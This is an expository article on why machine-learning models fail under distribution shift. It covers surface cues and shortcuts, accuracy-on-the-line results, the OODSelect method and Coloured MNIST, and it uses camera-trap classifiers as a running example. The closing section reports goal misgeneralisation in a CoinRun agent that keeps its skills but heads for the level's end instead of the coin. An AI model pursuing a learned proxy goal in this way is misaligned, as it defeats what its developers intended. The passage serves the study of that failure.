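# Why machine-learning models fail at the edges of their training distribution, and how far surface correlations explain it

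## Training distributions, distribution shift and surface cues

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with its correct label, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model can then score well on new photographs that resemble the training ones but lose accuracy, sometimes a great deal, on photographs from a different source. A popular explanation is that some superficial property of the input, such as the grass behind a cow, was correlated with the label in the training data, and the model learned to rely on it. It is hard to say how much of the lost accuracy this explains, because several other things can go wrong at the same time and produce errors that look the same.

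Wildlife cameras are a convenient example. Biologists fix them to trees or posts, and movement or heat triggers them. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, built a data set from such cameras because each one records the same scene for months, so a change of site is a clearly defined change of surroundings. Suppose a team trains an animal classifier on pictures from ten sites and then installs a camera at an eleventh.

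### What a held-out test measures

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. Nobody can write it down for photographs, because it depends on everything about how the dataset was made, including the sites, the seasons, the make of camera and who did the labelling.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the model f with the lowest average loss on the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label and ℓ a penalty for getting it wrong. This average estimates the expected loss over the whole training distribution P, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write as R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] for pairs (X, Y) from P. Neither expression depends on how f reaches its output. A classifier that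 identifies bobcats by their short tails therefore gets the same score as one that identifies them by the boulder behind them, if both get the same pictures right.

To check a trained model, developers test it on examples they set aside at random before training. Because the split is random, these examples also come from the training distribution, P, and the model's accuracy on them is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues describe passing this test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from P. Because the guarantee is only about the average, it can hide failures on rare cases. If one training picture in a thousand shows snow, a classifier that fails on every snowy picture loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The guarantee also doesn't cover data from any other distribution, and even a change of season can shift the distribution. Beery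 and colleagues took training pictures from even days and test pictures of the same sites from odd days, because splitting at a single date would have introduced different vegetation and animals.

Data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), so a coyote at an unfamiliar site counts as OOD. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), however, most work on detecting OOD inputs uses the term only for inputs of a new class, which would exclude the coyote.

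An input lies at the "edge" of a training distribution when it falls in a region where P puts little or no probability. The inputs in an OOD data set need not lie there. If the eleventh camera differs only in taking more of its pictures at night, every one of them may closely resemble pictures in the training set. Inputs at the edge have little or no coverage, meaning that the training data represent the region around them sparsely or not at all. If coverage were completely absent, generalisation would no longer be a meaningful problem, since, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out, no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution.

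### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training, p(x, y), and in use, q(x, y). A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and the standard kinds of shift come from changing one factor while holding its partner fixed. With the formulas as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) states them, and the eleventh camera as the example:

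- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). The new camera has an infrared flash and looks out on sand. The pictures are different, but any given picture would get the same label at either place.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). Bobcats are common at the new site and were rare at the old ones. A picture of a bobcat looks the way it always did.
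- Concept shift: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x). The old team labelled hares and rabbits alike as "rabbit", and the new team keeps them apart, so the same picture now has a different right answer.

Many researchers call any change in p(y | x) concept shift, even if the input distribution also changes, as *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) does. This looser definition is more practical and is the one used below.

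The types of shift can overlap, because label shift can also change p(y | x). Suppose a coyote and a bobcat are equally likely to produce a certain blurred night picture. If 80% of the animals at the old sites are coyotes and the rest are bobcats, the picture shows a coyote with probability 0.8. If coyotes make up 30% at the new site, the probability is 0.3. The animals look the same as before, so this is label shift, but p(y | x) has changed for that picture. It stays the same only for pictures that identify the species with certainty. Older theory often left out such ambiguous cases by assuming a labelling function y = f(x), which gives each input exactly one correct label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues for a conditional distribution instead, which allows for label noise and for hidden causes that affect both input and label.

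A team that notices a shift may also be unable to tell what caused it. If the pictures from one camera get darker, the nights may be getting longer or the sensor may be failing. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes changes in the world from changes in the pipeline that turns the world into recorded features, and notes that a shift in the features does not by itself show whether the world or the pipeline changed.

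### Core features, surface cues and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the input that predicts the label both in training and in use. A bobcat's tail length and coat pattern are core features. A surface cue predicts the label in training but not reliably in use. If most of the bobcats in the training set were photographed by the one camera that faces a boulder, the boulder is a surface cue. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a surface cue. Finding a surface cue in a data set does not establish that a model trained on it has learned a shortcut, because the model may ignore the cue.

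*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) divides surface cues by origin into world-induced and sampling-induced. If bobcats prefer rocky ground, their link to rocks is world-induced, and even a perfect sample would contain it. Their link to one particular boulder is sampling-induced, because it comes only from where somebody put the camera, and better sampling would remove it.

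How strongly a learner tends to rely on a cue depends on the training examples that contradict it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) measures the share of training examples in which the cue points to the wrong label as ρ = 1 − P(y = b), where y is the true label and b is the label that the cue suggests. With ρ = 0.05, a classifier that uses only the cue is right on 95% of the training examples and wrong on the other 5%, which are the only training examples that penalize relying on the cue. The paper studies a case it treats as canonical, in which the core features predict the label perfectly and the cue does not, but the core features are harder to learn.

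Research papers usually call surface cues "spurious" features, and the word has two senses. In statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal: it arose by chance, or a third variable drives both of the others. In machine learning it more often means a correlation that is not stable across settings. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes the two senses as non-causal and non-robust, and credits Schwartz and Stanovsky with the same observation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to see what researchers actually mean. They found that 44% appealed to whether a correlation generalises and 4% to causality. (Others asked whether it was relevant to the task, harmful, or something a human would use; a paper could fall under several headings.)

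A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights. The phase of the moon drives both, and changing the tide would not change the brightness of the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense. It is also dependable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. From here on, "spurious" has only the second sense, not stable across settings, so moonlight does not count as a surface cue for tides. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use the word the same way in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

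In practice the two senses often pick out the same features, and Eisenstein gives a reason. Complicated causal systems consist of fairly independent parts, and a change of setting tends to disturb only a few of them. Moving a camera, for example, changes the background of its pictures but not the tails of the bobcats in them. A correlation that depends on how often two unrelated things occur together is therefore fragile, while one that comes from what the label means breaks only if the meaning changes.

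Calling a correlation "stable across settings" requires saying which settings. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely do so, and they note that if stability had to hold across all possible distributions, every correlation would be spurious, since some distribution will always break it. Rocky ground is a good feature for a team that will only ever work in one mountain range. The task matters too. For a habitat classifier, the background is relevant and the animal is a distraction, as Steinmann and colleagues observe of a similar case with birds. Whether something is a surface cue therefore depends on both the data and the intended use, so inspecting the training set alone cannot establish it.

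### The shortcut thesis and its rivals

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the boldest case for surface cues as an explanation. It argues that many failures of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) are symptoms of one underlying problem, shortcut learning. It applies this explanation to very different failures, including a classifier that misses cows on a beach, a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital an X-ray came from and used that hospital's pneumonia rate, and a hiring tool that preferred men.

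According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, by Geirhos and colleagues, only some of the decision rules that fit the training data also pass a held-out test from the same distribution, and only some of those keep working on data that differ systematically. The rule the developers intended is in this last group. The paper illustrates this with toy images of stars and moons in which shape, the number of white pixels and position all predict the category. A rule based on any of these features passes the held-out test, so the test can't show which one a network has learned. Standard training settles on whatever features suffice to separate the categories. On this account, a network that fails on new data has still generalised, but not "in the intended direction".

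There is a difficulty with the definition. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its results, as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks and fails under more demanding conditions. On that definition almost any model that passes the held-out test and fails elsewhere has learned a shortcut, including one that simply never had an example of the new kind of input, and the thesis comes close to being true by definition. It becomes testable if a shortcut has to rely on an identifiable surface cue, as in the definition above. Then it has competition. For any given fall in accuracy there are four candidate explanations:

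1. The model learned a surface cue, which went with the label in training and does not in use.
2. The training data left the rule undetermined: several rules fitted equally well, and training returned one that fails elsewhere.
3. The training data did not cover the input, so that little or nothing fixed the model's output there.
4. The new inputs are harder for any model to classify, or their relation to the label has changed.

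These explanations can all be true of the same mistake because they concern different things: what the model relies on, why training led it there, where the data were thin, and how well any model could have done. Suppose the classifier mistakes a bobcat for a coyote in a grainy infrared picture taken on sand at the eleventh site. The training set had no bobcats on sand. A rule based on tails and a rule based on the boulder both fitted the training pictures, and training happened to produce the boulder rule. The grain also makes the tail hard to see.

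Real deployments are mixed in the same way as the thought experiment. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the failures of camera-trap classifiers in new regions to a combination of changed backgrounds and previously unseen species. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, sort falls in accuracy by what changed in the data: more hard inputs of a familiar kind, a different relation between input and label, or inputs that were rare or unseen in training. Their scheme has no separate category for surface cues or undetermined rules, because these are facts about the model and its training.

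The explanations still imply different remedies. The simplest remedy to consider is more training data of the same kind, which for the biologists means more pictures from the same ten sites.

When a model fails because it relies on a surface cue, the effect of more data depends on whether the training set includes exceptions, meaning examples in which the cue does not match the label. Without exceptions, more data only reinforce the cue; *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) states that the training set must contain examples in which the correlation fails. If 5% of the pictures are exceptions, going from 10,000 pictures to a million raises the number of exceptions from 500 to 50,000. Their weight in the average loss stays at 5%, but a large network can no longer memorise them one at a time so easily, which Steinmann and colleagues mention as a way for such networks to keep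 a shortcut. More data can therefore bring some improvement if the core features suffice to predict the label, but sometimes they don't. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, in which case the most accurate classifier on the training distribution has to use the ink, however many images there are. Geirhos and colleagues hold more generally that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a data set grows by some orders of magnitude.

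If the training data don't determine which rule a model learns, adding more pictures doesn't help as long as the competing rules agree on all of them. If the data favour the wrong rule, models trained identically except for their random starting point should share the same defects. If the data leave the choice open, D'Amour and colleagues expect such models to have matching in-distribution accuracy but to diverge on data from outside the training distribution.

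More data from the same distribution should help most when the problem is thin coverage. A kind of picture that turns up once in 10,000 will appear about once in a set of 10,000 and about a hundred times in a set of a million. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary maximum-likelihood training on the old data alone is enough if only the inputs shift and the model can express the true relation. For a large set of such problems, the avoidable loss on the new inputs shrinks in proportion to Tr(T S⁻¹)/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples, and S and T are the Fisher information matrices for the training inputs and the new inputs. These matrices measure how precisely each set of inputs would determine the model's parameters. The trace is large when the new inputs depend on parameters that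 the old inputs barely constrain, so poor coverage slows improvement but does not stop it. It is doubtful that any practical image classifier can express the true relation, and one that cannot may never learn to handle a kind of input that is absent from training, however large n is.

More data helps with harder inputs only up to a point. Training on more grainy pictures may help a classifier handle the grain, but no number of them will recover the missing parts of an animal that was mostly out of the frame. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, adding more of the old data can do harm. For example, another ten thousand hares labelled "rabbit" will make the classifier more confident in an answer that the new team counts as wrong. In such cases, Cai and colleagues suggest labelling new data from the place of use or finding additional input variables that make the relation the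 same in both places.

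## How far accuracy falls on new data, and whether better models fall less

The drop in accuracy on new data varies widely. In the best-known experiment, image classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points on new photographs that the researchers had chosen to be as similar as possible to the original test photographs. One camera-trap classifier lost about 60 percentage points.

### The size of the fall

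ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for years to train and compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether repeated comparisons on the same test images had produced models that did well on those images but few others. They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure, with candidate photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected the ones that showed a given class. An image's "selection frequency" was the share of workers who selected it. The researchers then drew ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

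Every model did worse on the new images. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point either way. Overfitting to the old test set was also an unlikely cause, because each point gained on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Later models had had more opportunity to overfit, so if they had done so, their gains should have carried over less and less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the two sets of images came from different distributions despite their efforts to match them, probably because of small variations in how people had annotated the images. When they instead took the images with the highest selection frequencies from the same pool, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original level, compared with 11.8 points below it for the matched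 set.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. With about ten workers per image, a selection frequency is a noisy estimate. The Flickr pool contained many poor examples, so a Flickr image with a measured frequency of 0.75 was more likely than an ImageNet image with the same measurement to be a worse image that had scored high by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per image, selection frequencies averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained, so roughly two thirds of the fall seems to come from images that people also found harder to match to their labels.

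Accuracy can fall much further in the field. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that biologists put far too much trust in benchmark scores. Their article is a perspective piece without new experiments, and its most striking example is a 2020 camera-trap study. A network trained on over 3 million images from 18 studies across the United States reached about 97% accuracy within its training domain, but as little as 36% on other data sets from the same region. The 36% is the low end of the results, so it shows how far accuracy can fall rather than how far it typically falls. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also call most, if not all, current measures of transferability severely misleading outside tightly constrained settings, since benchmark scores can be unrelated to real error rates or even inversely related to them. The handful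 of cases they present is too few to support such a broad claim.

The fall in accuracy can also differ between models that do equally well on data like their training data. In the Camelyon17 dataset, the task is to tell whether a tissue image contains tumour. Models are trained on images from several hospitals and then tested on images from a new one, where staining and imaging differ. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance level for a yes-or-no task) to 95% at the new hospital.

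### What accuracy on the line means

Camelyon17 turned out to be an exception. On many other data sets, a model's ID accuracy predicts its OOD accuracy with surprising precision.

This finding comes from plots in which each point is a model trained on data from one distribution. The horizontal axis shows the model's accuracy on a held-out ID test set and the vertical axis shows its accuracy on an OOD test set, so a model on the diagonal is equally accurate on both. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) drew such plots for ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. On ImageNetV2, all 78 models without special robustness training lay below the diagonal and almost exactly on one rising line. Miller and colleagues extended the work to more than 3,000 models and other kinds of data. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in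 ten classes, a straight line accounted for 99.5% of the variance in accuracy on a remade test set. For satellite images the figure was 98.4%. The fit was looser for camera-trap images, at 88% for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for models that were not.

Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example, followed the same lines as modern networks. Longer training or more data from the same distribution moved a model along its line but not off it.

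Miller and colleagues transform each accuracy a into its probit, Φ⁻¹(a), before plotting it, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. They do this because a straight line fitted to raw accuracies can predict values below 0% or above 100%. For example, the line that Recht and colleagues first fitted to the raw ImageNet accuracies, new = 1.11 × old − 20.2, would give a model with an old accuracy of 15% a new accuracy of −3.5%. The probit scale also stretches the ends of the range, so a step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is about eleven times as long as a step from 50% to 51%. Straight lines fit the accuracies clearly better after the transformation.

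The line then has the equation

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset.

The offset is the transformed OOD accuracy of a model with 50% ID accuracy, and the slope is how much transformed OOD accuracy rises for each unit of transformed ID accuracy. With a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.4, a model with 50% ID accuracy gets 34% OOD, one with 90% gets 81%, and one with 99% gets 97%. The transformed gap is 0.4 for all three, but the gap in percentage points shrinks from about 16 to 9 to 2.

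Whether better models fall less depends on how the fall is measured. The best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 98.4% to 95.5% accuracy on their remade test set, and a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The better model lost far fewer percentage points (2.9 against 12.5), but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weaker model's error rate less than doubled.

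Because ID accuracy predicts so much, Taori and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that controls for it. They call it effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the standard and the shifted test set, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the standard one. A model with positive ρ lies above the line. Few did. Most training methods that were meant to make models robust had little or no effect on natural shifts. Much larger and more diverse training sets sometimes helped, but in the best case on ImageNetV2 they only cut the fall from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network that had trained on 300 times as much data as usual sat slightly below the line.

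Nobody has fully explained the line, but two toy models produce one. The model of Recht and colleagues, which includes no surface cues, gives every image a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the transformed accuracy is (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1). This is linear in s for any test set, so the transformed accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. If the new images are harder on average, the points tend to lie below the diagonal.

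Miller and colleagues use a two-class problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around the point μy, in d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), so its transformed accuracy is simply θ·μ / σ‖θ‖, a ratio of signal to noise. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ to γσ. Substituting these gives

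new transformed accuracy = (α/γ) × old transformed accuracy + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term shrinks like 1/√d and all the classifiers fall near one line with slope α/γ. The proof requires Δ to be independent of θ, which means the shift must not specifically affect anything the classifiers have learned to use. The theorem therefore doesn't cover shifts that break a surface cue the classifiers rely on, which is the case that matters most here.

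### Does a rising line mean that shortcuts are rare?

According to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, researchers have often read the line as evidence that surface cues do little harm in practice. These researchers argue, roughly, that a classifier that identifies bobcats by the boulder gains accuracy at the old sites and loses it at the new one. If such shortcuts were common, the models with the highest ID accuracy would often be the ones that relied on them most, and they would do worst on new data. The line would then slope downwards, which it almost never does.

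This only works if the models differ in how much they use the cue. Suppose there are two classes, and the cue points to the right one in 90% of the training pictures but only 50% of the new ones. Suppose also that every model follows the cue on 30% of pictures and uses core features on the rest.

- A model that is right 70% of the time when it uses core features gets 76% ID and 64% OOD.
- A model that is right 90% of the time when it uses them gets 90% ID and 78% OOD.

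The line slopes upward, twelve points below the diagonal, and the cue causes the entire drop in accuracy. If accuracy on core features is instead fixed at 80% and use of the cue varies, the line slopes downward. A model that follows the cue on 30% of pictures gets 83% ID and 71% OOD, while one that follows it on 60% gets 86% and 62%. The direction of the line depends on whether the models in the plot vary more in their skill with core features or in their reliance on the cue. Reliance that they all share doesn't affect the direction, and models trained on the same data with the same objective may well share much of it.

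Miller and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on shared reliance on surface correlations, though its purpose was slightly different. They took models trained only on ImageNet and used them, without further training, to classify the CIFAR-10 test images and a remade version of that test set. These models could not have learned habits peculiar to the CIFAR-10 training data. When their accuracy on the remade set was plotted against their accuracy on the original, the points formed a line below the diagonal that marks equal accuracy, but closer to it than the line for models trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues took this to mean that part of the usual fall comes from bias acquired in training, and part from new images that are harder for current methods.

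### Inverse correlations among more varied models

The rising line may partly reflect which models researchers chose to compare, so a more varied collection might show a different pattern. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested this on Camelyon17. They started with ten networks that the data set's creators had trained from different random starting points. They froze everything except the last layer, then retrained that layer with ten random seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models.

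To get more variety, they also trained last-layer classifiers in groups of 24 with a penalty. The penalty sums, over every pair of classifiers in a group, the dot product of their gradients with respect to the frozen features. This dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features, so minimising it pushes them towards different features.

For nearly all ten starting networks, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fell as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose over part of the range. The pattern was faint among the ordinary models because their ID accuracies hardly differed. It was obvious among the diverse models, which also showed a range where both accuracies rose together. OOD accuracy apparently peaks, after which further gains in ID accuracy lower it. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, the pattern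 disappeared and the plotted points formed a vertical streak. An earlier large study had reported the same kind of streak and no trade-off.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations on four of five other data sets, where they used well-known training methods without the diversity penalty. The pattern is therefore not limited to the artificially diverse models, which nobody would normally deploy. In one of these data sets, models sorted the abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 subject categories, with training and test abstracts from different periods. Another was Waterbirds, an artificial set in which the background is a known surface cue. There they measured OOD performance by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

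These results show that trade-offs do occur on real data. They don't establish that a cue causes each one, and the experiment doesn't identify a cue for Camelyon17. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can be enough to turn the correlation negative.

### OODSelect

Salaudeen and colleagues kept a broad range of models and examined the choice of test images instead. An OOD test set usually mixes easy and strange images, and averaging over them all may hide a group on which better models do worse. Their method, OODSelect, searches for such a group.

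1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the ID training data, between 710 and 4,200 of them depending on the data set, and record each model's transformed ID accuracy.
2. Run every model on every OOD example and fill in a table Z, with Zᵢⱼ = 1 if model i gets example j right and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Choose a subset size S and give every example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. A model's OOD accuracy is now its weighted average over the examples.
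4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)². The first term is the correlation across models, and the second keeps the weights adding up to about S. In practice the weights end up close to 0 or 1, which defines a subset.
5. Compute the correlation on that subset for models that played no part in choosing it.

The largest effect appeared in chest X-rays. The models learned from four public collections to detect whether an X-ray showed a medical finding, and the OOD images came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Across models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, the camera-trap data of Beery and colleagues, the models learned from three sites and were tested on a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 on all the test pictures and −0.77 on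 a subset of about 1,000. Pictures in that subset tended to be infrared or to show half-hidden bobcats, and the excluded ones included daylight pictures with a bobcat in the middle of the frame.

Other data sets gave smaller subsets. This is the largest one for each benchmark on which the correlation was still about −0.3 or lower:

| Data | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
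| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic or non-toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects in photographs from a different collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

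The method doesn't always find a large subset, as the PACS result shows. The preprint says the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of aggregation. The abstract of the conference version says it "can be" one, which fits the spread in the table better.

### Does choosing the examples spoil the result?

A search that minimises a correlation tends to find a low one, so the controls matter. As a control, Salaudeen and colleagues drew random subsets of the same sizes. These kept the strong positive correlation of the full set, so small samples alone don't produce the low correlations.

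They also took the examples that the most models got wrong, and there the correlation was close to zero. They conclude that OODSelect does not simply collect hard images. On its own, this control is weaker than it looks, because nearly all models fail on the hardest images, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The skill-and-difficulty model supports the same conclusion better. In that model, a more skilled classifier is more likely to be right on every image, so accuracy on any set of images should rise with skill. A reliable negative correlation therefore means that the new images don't all lie on one scale from easy to hard.

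The most important control is to use separate models for selecting the test images and for the comparison. A better model can lose to a worse one on selected images because the two make different mistakes, even if neither relies on a shortcut. Suppose model A gets 80% of the images right and model B 75%, with A alone right on 10% and B alone right on 5%. If the 10% that only A gets right are removed, B beats A on the remaining images by 83% to 78%. Taori and colleagues found a related effect with ImageNet-A, a test set of images that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network scored near chance on it, and for more accurate models each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

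The negative correlation remained when the researchers switched to fresh models, though it should have disappeared if OODSelect had merely exploited accidents of this kind. It was weaker but still present when the fresh models had entirely different architectures, such as vision transformers instead of convolutional ResNets. So the selected images share something that makes a whole population of models behave alike.

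A correlation doesn't show how many points of accuracy are at stake, so it is less clear how much this matters in practice. For the X-rays, the loss on the 55,000 selected images could be quite small. That subset is 3.3 times as large as the remainder, and accuracy on the full set rises with ID accuracy. As a rough bound, ignoring the probit transformation, accuracy on the remaining images must therefore rise more than 3.3 times as steeply as it falls on the selected ones. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, by Jarvis, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations don't establish that. A correlation of −0.60 means that models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse on the selected images, but the best model need not be the worst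 on them.

It is also hard to say what the selected images have in common. The X-ray subset contained significantly more patients with certain pleural conditions, 68% against 61%, but almost the same share of X-rays without a finding, so a change in the mix of labels is not the explanation. For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues used language and vision models to generate descriptions, such as frost and motion blur, but did not find them consistent. Selecting the images farthest from the training images in another network's internal representation usually gave positive correlations, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to produce the effect.

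Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to surface cues, and one of their side results fits this explanation. Vision-language models, which had not been trained specifically on the ID data, showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for Camelyon17. The negative correlations may therefore depend on what a model learns from the ID training set. The researchers warn against interpreting the positive correlations as robustness, partly because the vision-language models may have seen all of these public images before.

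A change in labelling convention could produce the same pattern even if no cue were involved. Suppose the old team labelled hares "rabbit" and the new team does not. The classifier that best learned the old labels will be wrong about hares most reliably under the new ones, so a search for images on which better models do worse would pick out the hares. This is less of a concern for Terra Incognita, which comes from a single data set, than for X-rays from five separate collections. Neither the random subsets nor the fresh models would rule out this explanation, because the pattern would be real and would recur in every new model. Showing that a cue is responsible requires identifying it and then changing it while keeping the rest of the image the same.

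## Why training data often fail to settle which rule a model learns

Whether a model learns a shortcut depends partly on how well the surface cue predicts the label in training, compared with the core feature. If the cue predicts better, a model that minimises average loss has to use it. If the two predict equally well, the model can fit the training examples equally well with either. The hardest case to explain is when the model uses the cue even though the core feature predicts better.

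### When the cue predicts better

Arjovsky and colleagues built a data set, Coloured MNIST, in which colour is a better guide to the training labels than shape. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, and labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1. Then they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape agrees with the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that colour usually matched the label in the training set but usually didn't in the test set.

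Take a simplified version with a single training distribution. Colour agrees with the label on 90% of the training images and on 10% of the images in use, and for any given label, colour and shape are right or wrong independently of each other. The training images then fall into four groups:

| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Shape wrong | 22.5% | 2.5% |

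Colour and shape disagree on 30% of the images. Colour is right on 22.5% of all images and shape on 7.5%, so the odds favour colour by 3 to 1 when they disagree. The most accurate rule for the training data therefore always follows colour. This rule gets 90% in training and on a held-out test, but 10% in use. A rule that follows shape gets 75% in training, on the held-out test and in use, so the wrong rule scores 15 points higher on the held-out test. More training data would only help estimate the 3-to-1 odds more precisely.

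In the original experiment, colour matched the label on 80% of images in one training set and 90% in the other. An ordinary network trained on both sets reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained on greyscale versions of the same images reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, because good performance on the training distribution conflicts with good performance in use. Their real-world example is the skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks. They doubt that such conflicts are the usual problem in perception, where the relevant features often identify the label with high certainty. Coloured MNIST needed its flipped labels because shape would otherwise predict the label perfectly and colour would have no advantage.

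### When cue and core feature predict equally well

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program in a setting where two rules earned the same reward. They used reinforcement learning, in which the program (the agent) tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which it starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. Software generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. No number of such levels could therefore have distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".

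The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that can't see coins will still bump into many of them, so it is a little hard to tell how completely the trained agent ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such accidents happen by making the coin invisible, and found that the trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

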